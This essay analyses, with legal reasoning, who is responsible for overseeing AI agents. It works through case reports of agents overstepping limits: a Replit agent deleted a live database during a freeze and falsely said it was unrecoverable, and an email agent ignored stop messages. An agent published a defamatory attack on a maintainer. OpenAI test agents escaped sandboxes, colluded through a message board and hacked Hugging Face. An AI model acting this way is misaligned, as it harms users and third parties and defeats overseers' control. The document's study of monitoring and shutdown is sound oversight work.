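Desai and Riedl cite two passages in it that count against the owner. According to the first, the principal's right of control presupposes that the principal can assess the agent's work, give new instructions and end the relationship at any time. According to the second, the agent must still decide what to do when the time comes to act, however detailed and clear the instructions are.

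They illustrate this with an assistant whose boss tells him at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. He picks a courier that charges $150, although two others charge $100 and $75. Since the boss stressed the urgency and set no price limit, the assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive one. The boss can set a limit next time only if she sees the bill.

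A right to watch an agent does not by itself create a duty to do so. That duty comes from section 7.05 of the *Restatement*, which concerns harm to other people. According to H2O's open casebook chapter *Tort Liability* (2025), a principal is liable if it was negligent in selecting, training, retaining or supervising the agent. The owner's month of work on the instructions is at best evidence that he trained the agent well. He could still have been negligent in supervising it, or in keeping it after it had gone wrong. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes negligent supervision as a failure to reasonably monitor or control one's agents.

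Good instructions can count against the principal. Under section 7.04, a principal is liable for wrongs that an agent commits with actual authority. H2O's example is hiring someone to fight a third person. When an agent does harm by following its specification, the specification shows that the principal authorised the act.

Section 7.05 is still not a rule about software. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt says he isn't applying agency law to AI agents directly. He suggests that lawmakers could create a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise them, limited to foreseeable harm. Desai and Riedl are more cautious. Because software can't consent to act for anyone and isn't deterred by the threat of a lawsuit, they use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They want an agent to explain any irreversible step before taking it, so the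 user can correct it, and to explain its actions afterwards, so the user can contest or reverse the result. This design proposal supports keeping a person able to intervene, but they don't derive a legal duty to watch from it.

One of their examples shows how an instruction to ask first can fail. OpenAI meant its Operator agent to request permission before any significant or irreversible action, but Operator bought a *Washington Post* reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him. He learned of the purchase from a credit card notification rather than from the agent, early enough to try to cancel the order or dispute the charge.

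Some practitioners are stricter than the lawyers. In *Principles of Responsible Work*, Bach, Bach and Bolton (2026), whose background is in software testing, hold that the operator always bears responsibility for an agent's behaviour, whether or not anyone watches it in real time, and can't just "prompt and pray". They would require human oversight even of very reliable AI, because they think someone must put things right when something fails, and a tool can't do that. But they say the operator must have real power to reject or repair the agent's work, and is only a scapegoat without it.

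People may be unable to watch an agent well enough for a duty to watch it to matter. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring might not be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Bach and colleagues describe how supervision breaks down in practice. An agent produces work faster than a person can study it, and unread work piles up until she can no longer judge any of it. Careful checking also uses up the time her employer bought the agent to save, so the employer tends to reward the people who check least. A legal duty to watch could then produce more people like the manager with her 400 alerts.

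The best reply is that the law asks for reasonable care, which doesn't mean catching every mistake. Software is also easier to watch than an employee in some ways. Desai and Riedl note that a programmer can make it report what it does and leave it little room to disobey, whereas a person can keep quiet. The agent's explanations are less dependable because they may not match how it arrived at an action, so the shop would do better to check what left its account. If the refund agent works too fast for anyone to supervise, the shop can slow it down or restrict what it may do. Either choice gives up some of the savings the shop bought the agent for, but that isn't a reason to owe customers less.

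### The duty begins with knowledge

It seems unfair to require people to act on what they don't know. H2O's example of negligent supervision is a pizza driver who always drives blindfolded for the thrill. His employer is liable for any car he hits, but only because the employer knows about the blindfold. On this view, the shop's owner may leave the agent alone until something gives him cause for concern, and must then act quickly.

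Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, once had almost exactly this rule for company directors. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), employees of an electrical equipment maker had fixed prices, and a shareholder sued the directors for failing to prevent it. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had no duty to set up a system to find wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect.

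This rewards ignorance, since a director who hears less has less to act on. Delaware's Court of Chancery responded to this problem in *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid around $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for gathering information and reporting it to them. The state's supreme court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and held that directors breach it if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to oversee it, so that warnings never reach them.

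*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what the duty requires. Three people died after eating ice cream contaminated with listeria. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received warnings about the company's hygiene for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for hearing about food safety. The court let the claim go ahead, although the company nominally complied with food safety rules. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that a company's officers, as well as its directors, have a duty of oversight within their own areas.

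The American retailer could follow the same pattern with its refund agent. Complaints and reports of unusual payments would need to reach someone who can stop the agent, and that person would have to read them. She wouldn't have to search every log for trouble, but a complaints inbox that the agent itself answers would not be enough.

Caremark is a low standard, however. Directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so a customer can't sue under it, and a shareholder must show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Most such claims fail. Ordinary negligence law sets a higher standard. According to a Penn State textbook, a negligent supervision claim depends on whether the employer knew, or should have known, that it needed to control the employee. "Should have known" covers an employer who would have learned of the problem by taking reasonable care.

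*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that, depending on how the law develops, records of what an agent did may become evidence for or against the person it acts for, and recommends designing them to serve either purpose. Keeping no records would be a poor defence for a deployer under the Delaware cases, because having no system is itself a way to breach the duty.

A reporting system also has to cover the ways the agent can fail. The customer wrongly refused over the jumper may complain, but the one who received £350 for the coat without the required approval has no reason to. A shop that relies on complaints alone will therefore miss the second mistake. It also needs an alert for large payments, and setting one up is already a form of monitoring. Someone who believes that the duty begins with knowledge can accept that the shop must be able to receive warnings, yet still reject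 continuing supervision because he denies that anyone must check the agent's ordinary work without a warning.

Good deployers often take responsibility for an agent's mistakes and also keep checking its work. Desai and Riedl cite a *New York Times* report about an entrepreneur who used AI tools to run an online business, including its customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing it to prevent further mistakes.

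### The duty follows the power to see and stop

All these rules assume that the deployer controls the agent. A shop that buys a finished customer-service product may see only the conversations and the refunds. Its supplier may be able to read the agent's intermediate steps, change its behaviour quickly and switch it off for every shop at once. If a duty makes sense only for someone who can carry it out, much of the duty to watch and stop the agent belongs to the supplier.

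Shavit and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in 2023, accepted that responsibility may vary with the setting. More may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses an agent to diagnose patients, while more should perhaps fall on the company when it sells the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic app. They had no firm recommendations yet for dividing accountability, and OpenAI, as a developer, had an interest in the answer.

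Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) turns the idea into a five-level scale, borrowing from British law on driverless cars. At the two lowest levels, the agent does narrow tasks under substantial supervision, and liability stays largely with the user. At levels three and four, liability begins to shift to developers and to the firms that build the model into a product. At level five, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and developers bear more of the liability because the user controls so little. Interface adds that deployers today often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power in contract negotiations with developers.

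Agency law is hard to apply to this arrangement because it presumes that each agent has an identifiable principal. *AI Agents are not ready* lists trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users as all shaping how an agent behaves. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues for adapting agency law to these multiple influences instead of abandoning it. Her "shadow principals" are the developers who design and market agents. According to the summary of her argument in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, these developers have a persistent but hidden influence over agents but fall outside the law's existing categories, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them.

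That influence can extend to the instructions themselves. Desai and Riedl describe the rules OpenAI published in February 2025 for its models' behaviour, which rank the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. If the shop is only a user of another company's product, its full specification may therefore rank below instructions it has never seen. Suppose the supplier has told the agent to offer store credit wherever possible. Customers would complain that the agent kept steering them away from refunds, and the owner would not find the cause in his own instructions.

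But a deployer partly chooses how much power it has. If duties simply followed power, a shop that bought an agent with no off switch would owe less than a shop that insisted on having an off switch. Involving several companies also raises the "problem of many hands" that Ryan and colleagues discuss, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible. The supplier also doesn't see everything, since it knows nothing about the December promise and the shop may have good reasons not to let it read customers' messages.

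A more defensible version counts the power a deployer could reasonably have had as well as the power it has. If a better product was available at a reasonable price, the shop is then responsible for buying one it couldn't stop. Different parties can also be responsible for different faults. The shop is better placed to notice when the agent breaks the shop's promises, and the supplier to notice when an update has made the agent worse in hundreds of shops, so each needs a way to warn the other.

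The manager spotted the £350 coat on the first day but couldn't switch off the agent because the supplier's help desk was closed until Monday. Her case is hard to settle with any simple division of responsibility. The supplier controlled the off switch but left nobody to use it over the weekend, and the owner had signed a contract that allowed this. The manager could still have asked the payment service on Friday evening to suspend the agent's access to the shop's account.

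## Agents run by individuals: Replit, a deleted inbox and MJ Rathbun

The manager of the clothing shop depended on an owner, a supplier and a payment service, whereas someone who runs an agent alone is usually both deployer and overseer. This makes it easier to tell which duty failed when the agent goes wrong. Three such cases became widely known in 2025 and 2026. Most of the evidence comes from the users' online posts and, in the MJ Rathbun case, also from the man the agent attacked.

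### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app by "vibe coding". He described what he wanted in plain English, and Replit's AI agent wrote the software. Replit's platform also held the app's database of business contacts.

Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing in the live system may change. Tom's Hardware quotes one of his directives as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". On the ninth day of the project, he found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him nobody could restore it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that this was wrong and that Replit's rollback function brought the data back.

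Lemkin worked with the agent day after day, but he probably wasn't watching when it deleted the data. One of his first posts refers to a deletion "between my last session and now", and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* also says he returned to the project and found the data gone. He said in a video that he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something. The Register reports that remark alongside a different error, in which the agent created a database of 4,000 invented people, so it may not refer to the freeze. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, claims that the agent invented these people to cover up the deletion, but The Register treats them as a separate mistake, and Lemkin was already complaining about fake data before he lost the database.

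Lemkin controlled the wording of his instructions, what data he put on the platform, and whether he kept using it. Whether the agent could reach the live database, and whether the platform enforced a freeze requested in chat, were up to Replit. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". According to Fortune (2025), he announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, improve its rollback system, and add a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. These changes limit what the agent can do or make its actions easier to undo, without relying on users to write better instructions.

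Better instructions would probably not have helped Lemkin, since the agent broke a clear rule when it deleted the database. Closer watching would probably not have saved the data either, because a delete command can finish before a person has read it. He needed the platform to hold the command until he approved it.

He did have a warning, since he had complained before the deletion that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and false reports. He could have copied the contacts somewhere else that evening, as an experienced programmer might have done. But Replit called itself "the safest place for vibe coding" and advertised to people with no coding skills, who might not know that an agent writing code could also erase their records.

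Lemkin kept using the agent after the deletion, although he now knew what it could do. On 20 July he wrote that there was no way to enforce a code freeze on such platforms, and by his account the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. Another written prohibition in capitals was clearly not going to stop it. He continued for a while before concluding that the service wasn't ready for commercial use.

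When asked what he had learned, Lemkin told Fortune that the same things would have happened anyway, but that he would have challenged the agent's statement about the lost data. The agent also generated an explanation for the deletion, which was that it "panicked" when a query came back empty. That explanation may be no more reliable than its statement about the rollback.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, a free agent program that people run on their own computers, to sort her email. It ran on a Mac mini, and she sent it messages from her phone. It had worked well on a small test inbox, so she asked it to check her real one and suggest what to archive or delete. She ended the instruction with "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison,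 2026).

The agent started deleting emails without asking. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's working text grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Her instruction was in the older part, and the summary left it out.

At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands to clear out everything old. Then she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

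Yue's messages telling the agent to stop could work only if the model acted on them, because they apparently reached it as more text, alongside her emails and its own plans. Killing the process works regardless of how the model responds, because it stops the program that carries out the model's commands.

OpenClaw did have a stop command that Yue could have sent by phone. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, other users told her that the developers had hard-coded the message "stop", so that the program halts the agent without leaving the decision to the model. If so, one word might have worked where her three longer messages failed. Version 2026.2.24 then added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the list, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, but both phrases match what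 she typed. The program still responds only when such a phrase stands alone, which a user watching her inbox disappear can't be expected to know. If she types a longer plea, it may again go to the model without triggering the stop command.

Yue's instruction was clear, but the agent lost it, so better wording would not have helped much. Storing the instruction in OpenClaw's memory file, which survives compaction, might have helped, and the agent afterwards offered to record her request as a permanent rule. But a stored rule is still text that the model might disregard, as Replit's agent disregarded the freeze. If Yue had let the agent read her email but not delete it, the messages would have been safe even after the agent lost her instruction.

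She was watching attentively enough to notice the deletions and object within a minute or so. Going straight to the Mac mini would have saved some of the emails, but only because she was close enough to run to it. If she had been on a train, the deletions would have continued, even though she had all the information she needed and full authority over the agent.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to move from a toy inbox to her whole account (Fortune, 2026). Her test could not have revealed the problem, because the small inbox never triggered compaction. The shop's owner is in a similar position when he relies on last year's returns.

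Huang argues from the Replit and inbox cases that users authorise a task and software checks individual operations, but the harm comes from many operations together. A record could show forty-seven approvals without revealing their combined effect. This is a fair criticism of step-by-step approval, but neither case is a good example of it. Lemkin and Yue had both forbidden the agent to act without permission. They did not approve a series of harmless-looking steps, and software that refused to delete anything without a person's approval would have protected them both. Huang's second argument, which draws on a Google DeepMind proposal, fits the MJ Rathbun case much better. It holds that an instruction whose expected outcome nobody can formally specify grants the agent a licence instead of setting it a task.

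### MJ Rathbun and the rejected code

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, one of the volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, rejected a small contribution from MJ Rathbun, an account run by an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human who understands any new code it accepts.

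Shambaugh also refused because he had set the task aside for beginners. He had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than he would have needed to write it, because he wanted to teach a new volunteer who might stay. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent responded on GitHub with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. The post accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and said he had rejected the code because he felt threatened. To support this, the agent had searched his past contributions and looked online for personal information about him. It presented some invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the episode, including "Fight back". The agent later published an apology, but the original attack stayed online and the agent went on submitting code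 to other projects.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its blog without reading his account or the full exchange. He also worried that an AI system screening him for a future job might find the post attacking him and believe it. Deleting the post would not have undone all of this, because strangers had already read it and formed an opinion of him.

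### What the operator set up

About a week later the agent's operator came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh published. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs in open-source projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had it schedule reminders for almost everything, so that it would check for replies, find new projects and submit code by itself. It also kept a blog, which the operator could read instead of receiving messages. The operator wrote, "On a day-to-day basis, I do very little guidance."

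OpenClaw agents take their personality from a file called SOUL.md. This one described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, push back when it was right, resist intimidation, champion free speech, and prefer charm to cruelty. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file prohibited being an "asshole" and leaking private information, and described everything else as "fair game".

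It isn't clear whether the attack went against this file or resulted from a flaw in it. A personal attack on a volunteer seems to break the file's only real rule, which was not to be an asshole. But the file also contained combative instructions to push back and call things out, and it had no rule about naming people or publishing accusations. A person would probably see that the rule against being an asshole should limit the other instructions, but the agent had to work that out for itself.

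The agent could also edit the file while it was running. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation to do so, and this one did too, provided that the agent told its user. The operator did not know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech were added or changed. The agent had spent some time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there. The instructions in force on the day of the attack may therefore not have been the ones the operator wrote. A deployer of an agent like this has to monitor its instructions as well as its behaviour.

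Nobody else can confirm the operator's claims that they did not order the attack, did not read the post before it appeared, and sent the agent only short messages. The operator's statement also contains the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though the surrounding denials suggest that the operator left out a "not". The personality file has a little more support because the agent's blog carried nearly the same version, but the operator could post on that blog too.

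The public evidence comes from GitHub. Shambaugh used its records to show that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. This activity makes it likely that software was doing the work, but it can't rule out a human who sent one message at the right moment. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but added that its owner could easily prompt it to. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat.

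If the operator ordered the attack, the agent only carried it out, and there was no failure of oversight. More likely, the agent acted without direction, which raises the question of whether the deployer met the duty to oversee it.

### What would have prevented the attack

A line in SOUL.md against writing about named people would probably have made the attack less likely, but few operators would have thought of it, since Shambaugh knew of no earlier case. A more general rule that the agent must show the operator every post and reply before publishing it would have worked without that foresight. By the operator's own account, the agent did report comments on its code, which gave the operator a chance to approve its replies, but the operator usually answered with words like "you respond, dont ask me".

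The operator ran the agent in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to keep their personal data from leaking, but other people had only the agent's personality file to protect them. The operator could have let the agent save drafts to the blog and kept control over publishing them.

An operator who checked the blog that Wednesday could have taken the attack down before many people had seen it, and could have stopped the agent with about 50 hours left in its three-day run. Checking the blog more closely would not have prevented publication, because each post was public before the operator could see it there.

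The agent messaged the operator about the negative feedback it was getting after linking to its post, and the operator says the whole reply was "you should act more professional". This limited intervention did not tell the agent to remove the post or to leave Shambaugh alone. It also relied on the agent to interpret a vague standard, when the agent had just misjudged a much plainer one.

The operator may not have read the post yet and may have thought the agent had merely been rude, though this isn't clear from the statement. But a report that people are angry about something an agent has published is a good reason to read it, and the post was on the blog the operator had set up to keep track of the agent. Pausing the agent would also have caused little disruption, because nobody was relying on MJ Rathbun's code, whereas the retailer that stops its refund agent has to pay staff to process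 refunds by hand.

The operator has not explained why the agent ran for six days after the attack appeared. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also lists this as an open question. Shambaugh suspects that the operator saw the story spread and was too curious about the experiment to end it, but the operator may instead have paid little attention for some of that time. Neither explanation is much of an excuse, because the agent had reported the criticism in its messages.

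### The operator's defence and Shambaugh's answer

The operator said in their defence that they did not order the attack or know of it beforehand, and that they meant well. They apologised only conditionally, writing that they were sorry "if this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

If all of that is true, the operator didn't intend the attack and perhaps couldn't have been expected to foresee this particular one. But that doesn't cover the six days after the criticism arrived. Of the four answers to whether instructions end the deployer's duty, only the one that requires just careful choice and instruction could excuse those days, and a file that permits almost everything is a poor example of careful instruction.

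A comment from the agent's account also argued that a boss can discipline, retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, but an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The comment is poor evidence about what happened, because it also claimed that the agent had deployed itself. Its argument is also mistaken, because the operator could edit the personality file, withdraw the agent's access to GitHub or switch off the virtual machine, and an employer has no comparable power over a person. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, its GitHub account became inactive.

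Shambaugh does not insist that the operator planned the attack. He thinks it matters little to the people harmed whether an owner was malicious or careless, because either can produce the same post, and in both cases nobody is correcting the agent. He is right about the harm, but intent still matters in judging the operator's conduct before publication, since someone who orders an attack is to blame for far more than poor supervision. Once the post was public and the complaints had reached the operator, the operator had a duty to take it down and stop the agent, whether or not the attack was planned.

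Hardly anyone else could have stepped in. OpenClaw runs on private computers, so no company can switch off all its agents. Because the operator rotated between models from several providers, no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. GitHub could have suspended the account, but that would not have shut down the program behind it.

Shambaugh accepts that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but says that finding out whose computer it runs on is impossible in practice. He wants AI agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, operators to be liable for them, and online platforms to have a duty to enforce these rules. A deployer can act on a complaint only after receiving it, and Shambaugh had nowhere to send his. In his first post, he asked the owner to get in touch and told readers who weren't sure whether the agent was theirs to check what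 their AI had been doing.

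## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face break-in

MJ Rathbun ran on a private computer, and only its anonymous operator could shut it down. OpenAI was far better placed to stop the agents that in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the models, chosen the tests and run the agents on its own systems, so it was both developer and deployer. It had monitoring tools, responders on call and the power to end any run. More than six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams had also seen agents reach the internet without permission.

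### Agents under test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, the company had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. These agents were not part of any customer product. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI has since released, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

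Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the agents' instructions out of its report. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI told the agents in writing to stay inside the sandbox. Still, the restrictions made OpenAI's intention fairly plain, and some agents described the attack in their reasoning as outside their task.

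OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion to the technical report, describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Telling an agent to ask first gives little protection if it accepts permission from another agent.

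The tasks were also partly to blame. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken.

### What staff knew and what they decided

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

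| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no stop |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline and then rebuilt it |
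| 7 July | Responders had fixed the weaknesses they knew about | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nobody knew that agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Nobody intervened |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's network | Responders began stopping the runs |
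| 20 July | Responders found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation entirely |

OpenAI knew by late May that its test agents had deviated and that the restrictions on them had failed. It had a duty to act from then on, even though it was not yet clear that the agents would attack another company.

By 27 June the responders knew which evaluation was causing the trouble and that its agents were communicating through a service meant for something else. Someone at OpenAI could have ended the run that day, but it isn't clear who. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff "determined" there was no need to stop. OpenAI uses the word "advised" instead, and has not named the person who received the advice or the person who had the authority to decide. Even if the on-call staff couldn't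 end the run themselves, they could have recommended that to whoever could.

The investigation on 27 June also missed that agents had obtained administrator access to the internal service the day before. Responders discovered this only after the service crashed on 4 July. Their response was much firmer this time. They took the service offline on 5 July, withdrew the agents' credentials and, on 6 July, told the software's maker about the weakness.

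Rebuilding the service wiped the message board as a side effect. When the evaluations resumed on 7 July, OpenAI had repaired the service but was still giving difficult or impossible tasks to persistent agents. The agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR's investigators don't know why so many ended at once, but nobody at OpenAI stopped them in response to the attack, since OpenAI didn't learn of its role until a week later.

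### Why the runs continued

People at OpenAI looked into what they were told, whereas staff at the trading firm Knight Capital left warnings unread in 2012. But the evidence at OpenAI was split among different people. The team that noticed the internet access in May did not handle the July incident. OpenAI says the leaders who handled it did not know that the message board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered.

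Staff also lacked a suitable category for the problem. OpenAI concedes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual classes of safety or security incident. In early July, staff treated the problem mainly as a security incident, which means finding the weakness, closing it and restoring the service. That works well when a software flaw is the only cause, but these agents kept looking for flaws, so closing one did not make it safe to restart them.

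The warning of 27 June may have looked ordinary because of the nature of the test. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice given that day, but responders might reasonably expect odd network activity from agents told to break into software. That partly excuses the responders. But the agents' task was to attack a particular program inside the test, yet they were moving through OpenAI's research network and passing notes between runs that should have been separate.

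On 27 June, the agents would continue unless someone had a good reason to stop them. As with MJ Rathbun, no customers were relying on the agents' work, so OpenAI would have lost some research time and computing power by pausing them.

Delay also did more damage here than it would with the refund agent, whose faulty version loses about the same amount every hour. OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, which made them more likely to do it again. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the internet access were available. Ending those runs in late May would have interrupted the behaviour and perhaps kept the model from learning it so well.

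OpenAI judges these failures slightly differently in its two accounts. In the technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the companion post it uses "should have". The evidence better supports "should have", because by 5 July OpenAI as a company had seen the internet access, the message board and the takeover of the internal service, even if no leader had connected them.

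### From the alert to the stop

The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

The responders didn't make the connection to Hugging Face until 20 July, after finding credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced because of the break-in. Suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own network had therefore been enough to justify stopping the runs on 19 July, although similar evidence had not been enough on 27 June.

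Stopping the evaluation did not stop the model everywhere. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work on that family of research models, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, staff found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. Even a deployer with complete legal and technical control needs a list of where its agents are running. OpenAI says it is developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, task or workload.

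### The new rules for escalation

OpenAI's revised process relies on monitors that examine an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem. These monitors already covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but none ran on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI now requires them whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

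When a monitor detects something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If staff meet both limits, a severe deviation should lead to a pause within about an hour of detection. More importantly, under the rule a run should now stop unless staff can show that the alert is wrong. On 27 June the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it. They could not have shown that the alert was wrong, because they had confirmed that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network.

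The rule leaves some room for evasion. A responder might call an alert a false positive because the activity seems harmless, even though it took place. The mandatory pause also applies only to the most severe alerts, so whoever sets the severity largely determines whether it applies. OpenAI is writing a list of triggers that will include unauthorised coordination between runs and attempts to get around boundaries. An employee's report should go through the same process as an automatic alarm, which would address what happened in May, when the warning came from people.

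OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically if paged staff don't respond quickly. Its eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. An automatic stop would help when a responder is asleep or has lost her phone, but not when responders read the alert and choose to let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI also promises to clarify who has the right to make certain decisions, including whether to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, tell affected outsiders or approve a restart. Approving restarts matters because OpenAI's worst decision may have been to restart the evaluations on 7 July. In its published plan, OpenAI has not yet assigned each decision to a person or team.

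OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post from 18 August, gives a second reason for tightening the rules. Early evidence suggested that Astra, the company's next model, might reach the level of cyber ability that OpenAI classes as "Critical". OpenAI paused some training of its latest models that summer while it strengthened its controls.

### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

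OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable in this case because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Phrases like "attacking third-party HF" are strong evidence for a monitor, and Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to aim at deceiving humans.

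But OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident it already understood. During the investigation, it improved the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor adjusted this way should do well on the same incident and may do worse on a different one. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, and too many false alarms could leave responders in the same position as the shop's manager with her 400 alerts.

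According to OpenAI's timeline, agents regained internet access a little over three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face. About 44 hours before that extraction, they had already broken into an application another organisation was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Paging someone "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach could therefore have been too late for the owner of that application.

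The claim also covers only detection. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff received an alert and let the run continue. A page on 9 or 10 July would have prevented the attack only if the responders had acted on it, so the 30-minute pause rule matters at least as much as the better monitor. If they had responded as quickly as they did on 19 July, they would have had most of a day to spare.

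Monitoring also helps only with the activity it covers, and some incidents, including one at a Medicare portal, became known late. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### An earlier pause that worked better

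OpenAI had already paused another model for similar behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods. The company had let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring.

In one internal evaluation, the model beat the record in a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. Its instructions were to post the results only to the company's Slack. It instead followed the contest's rules, which called for posting on GitHub, and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and deliberately evaded a security check.

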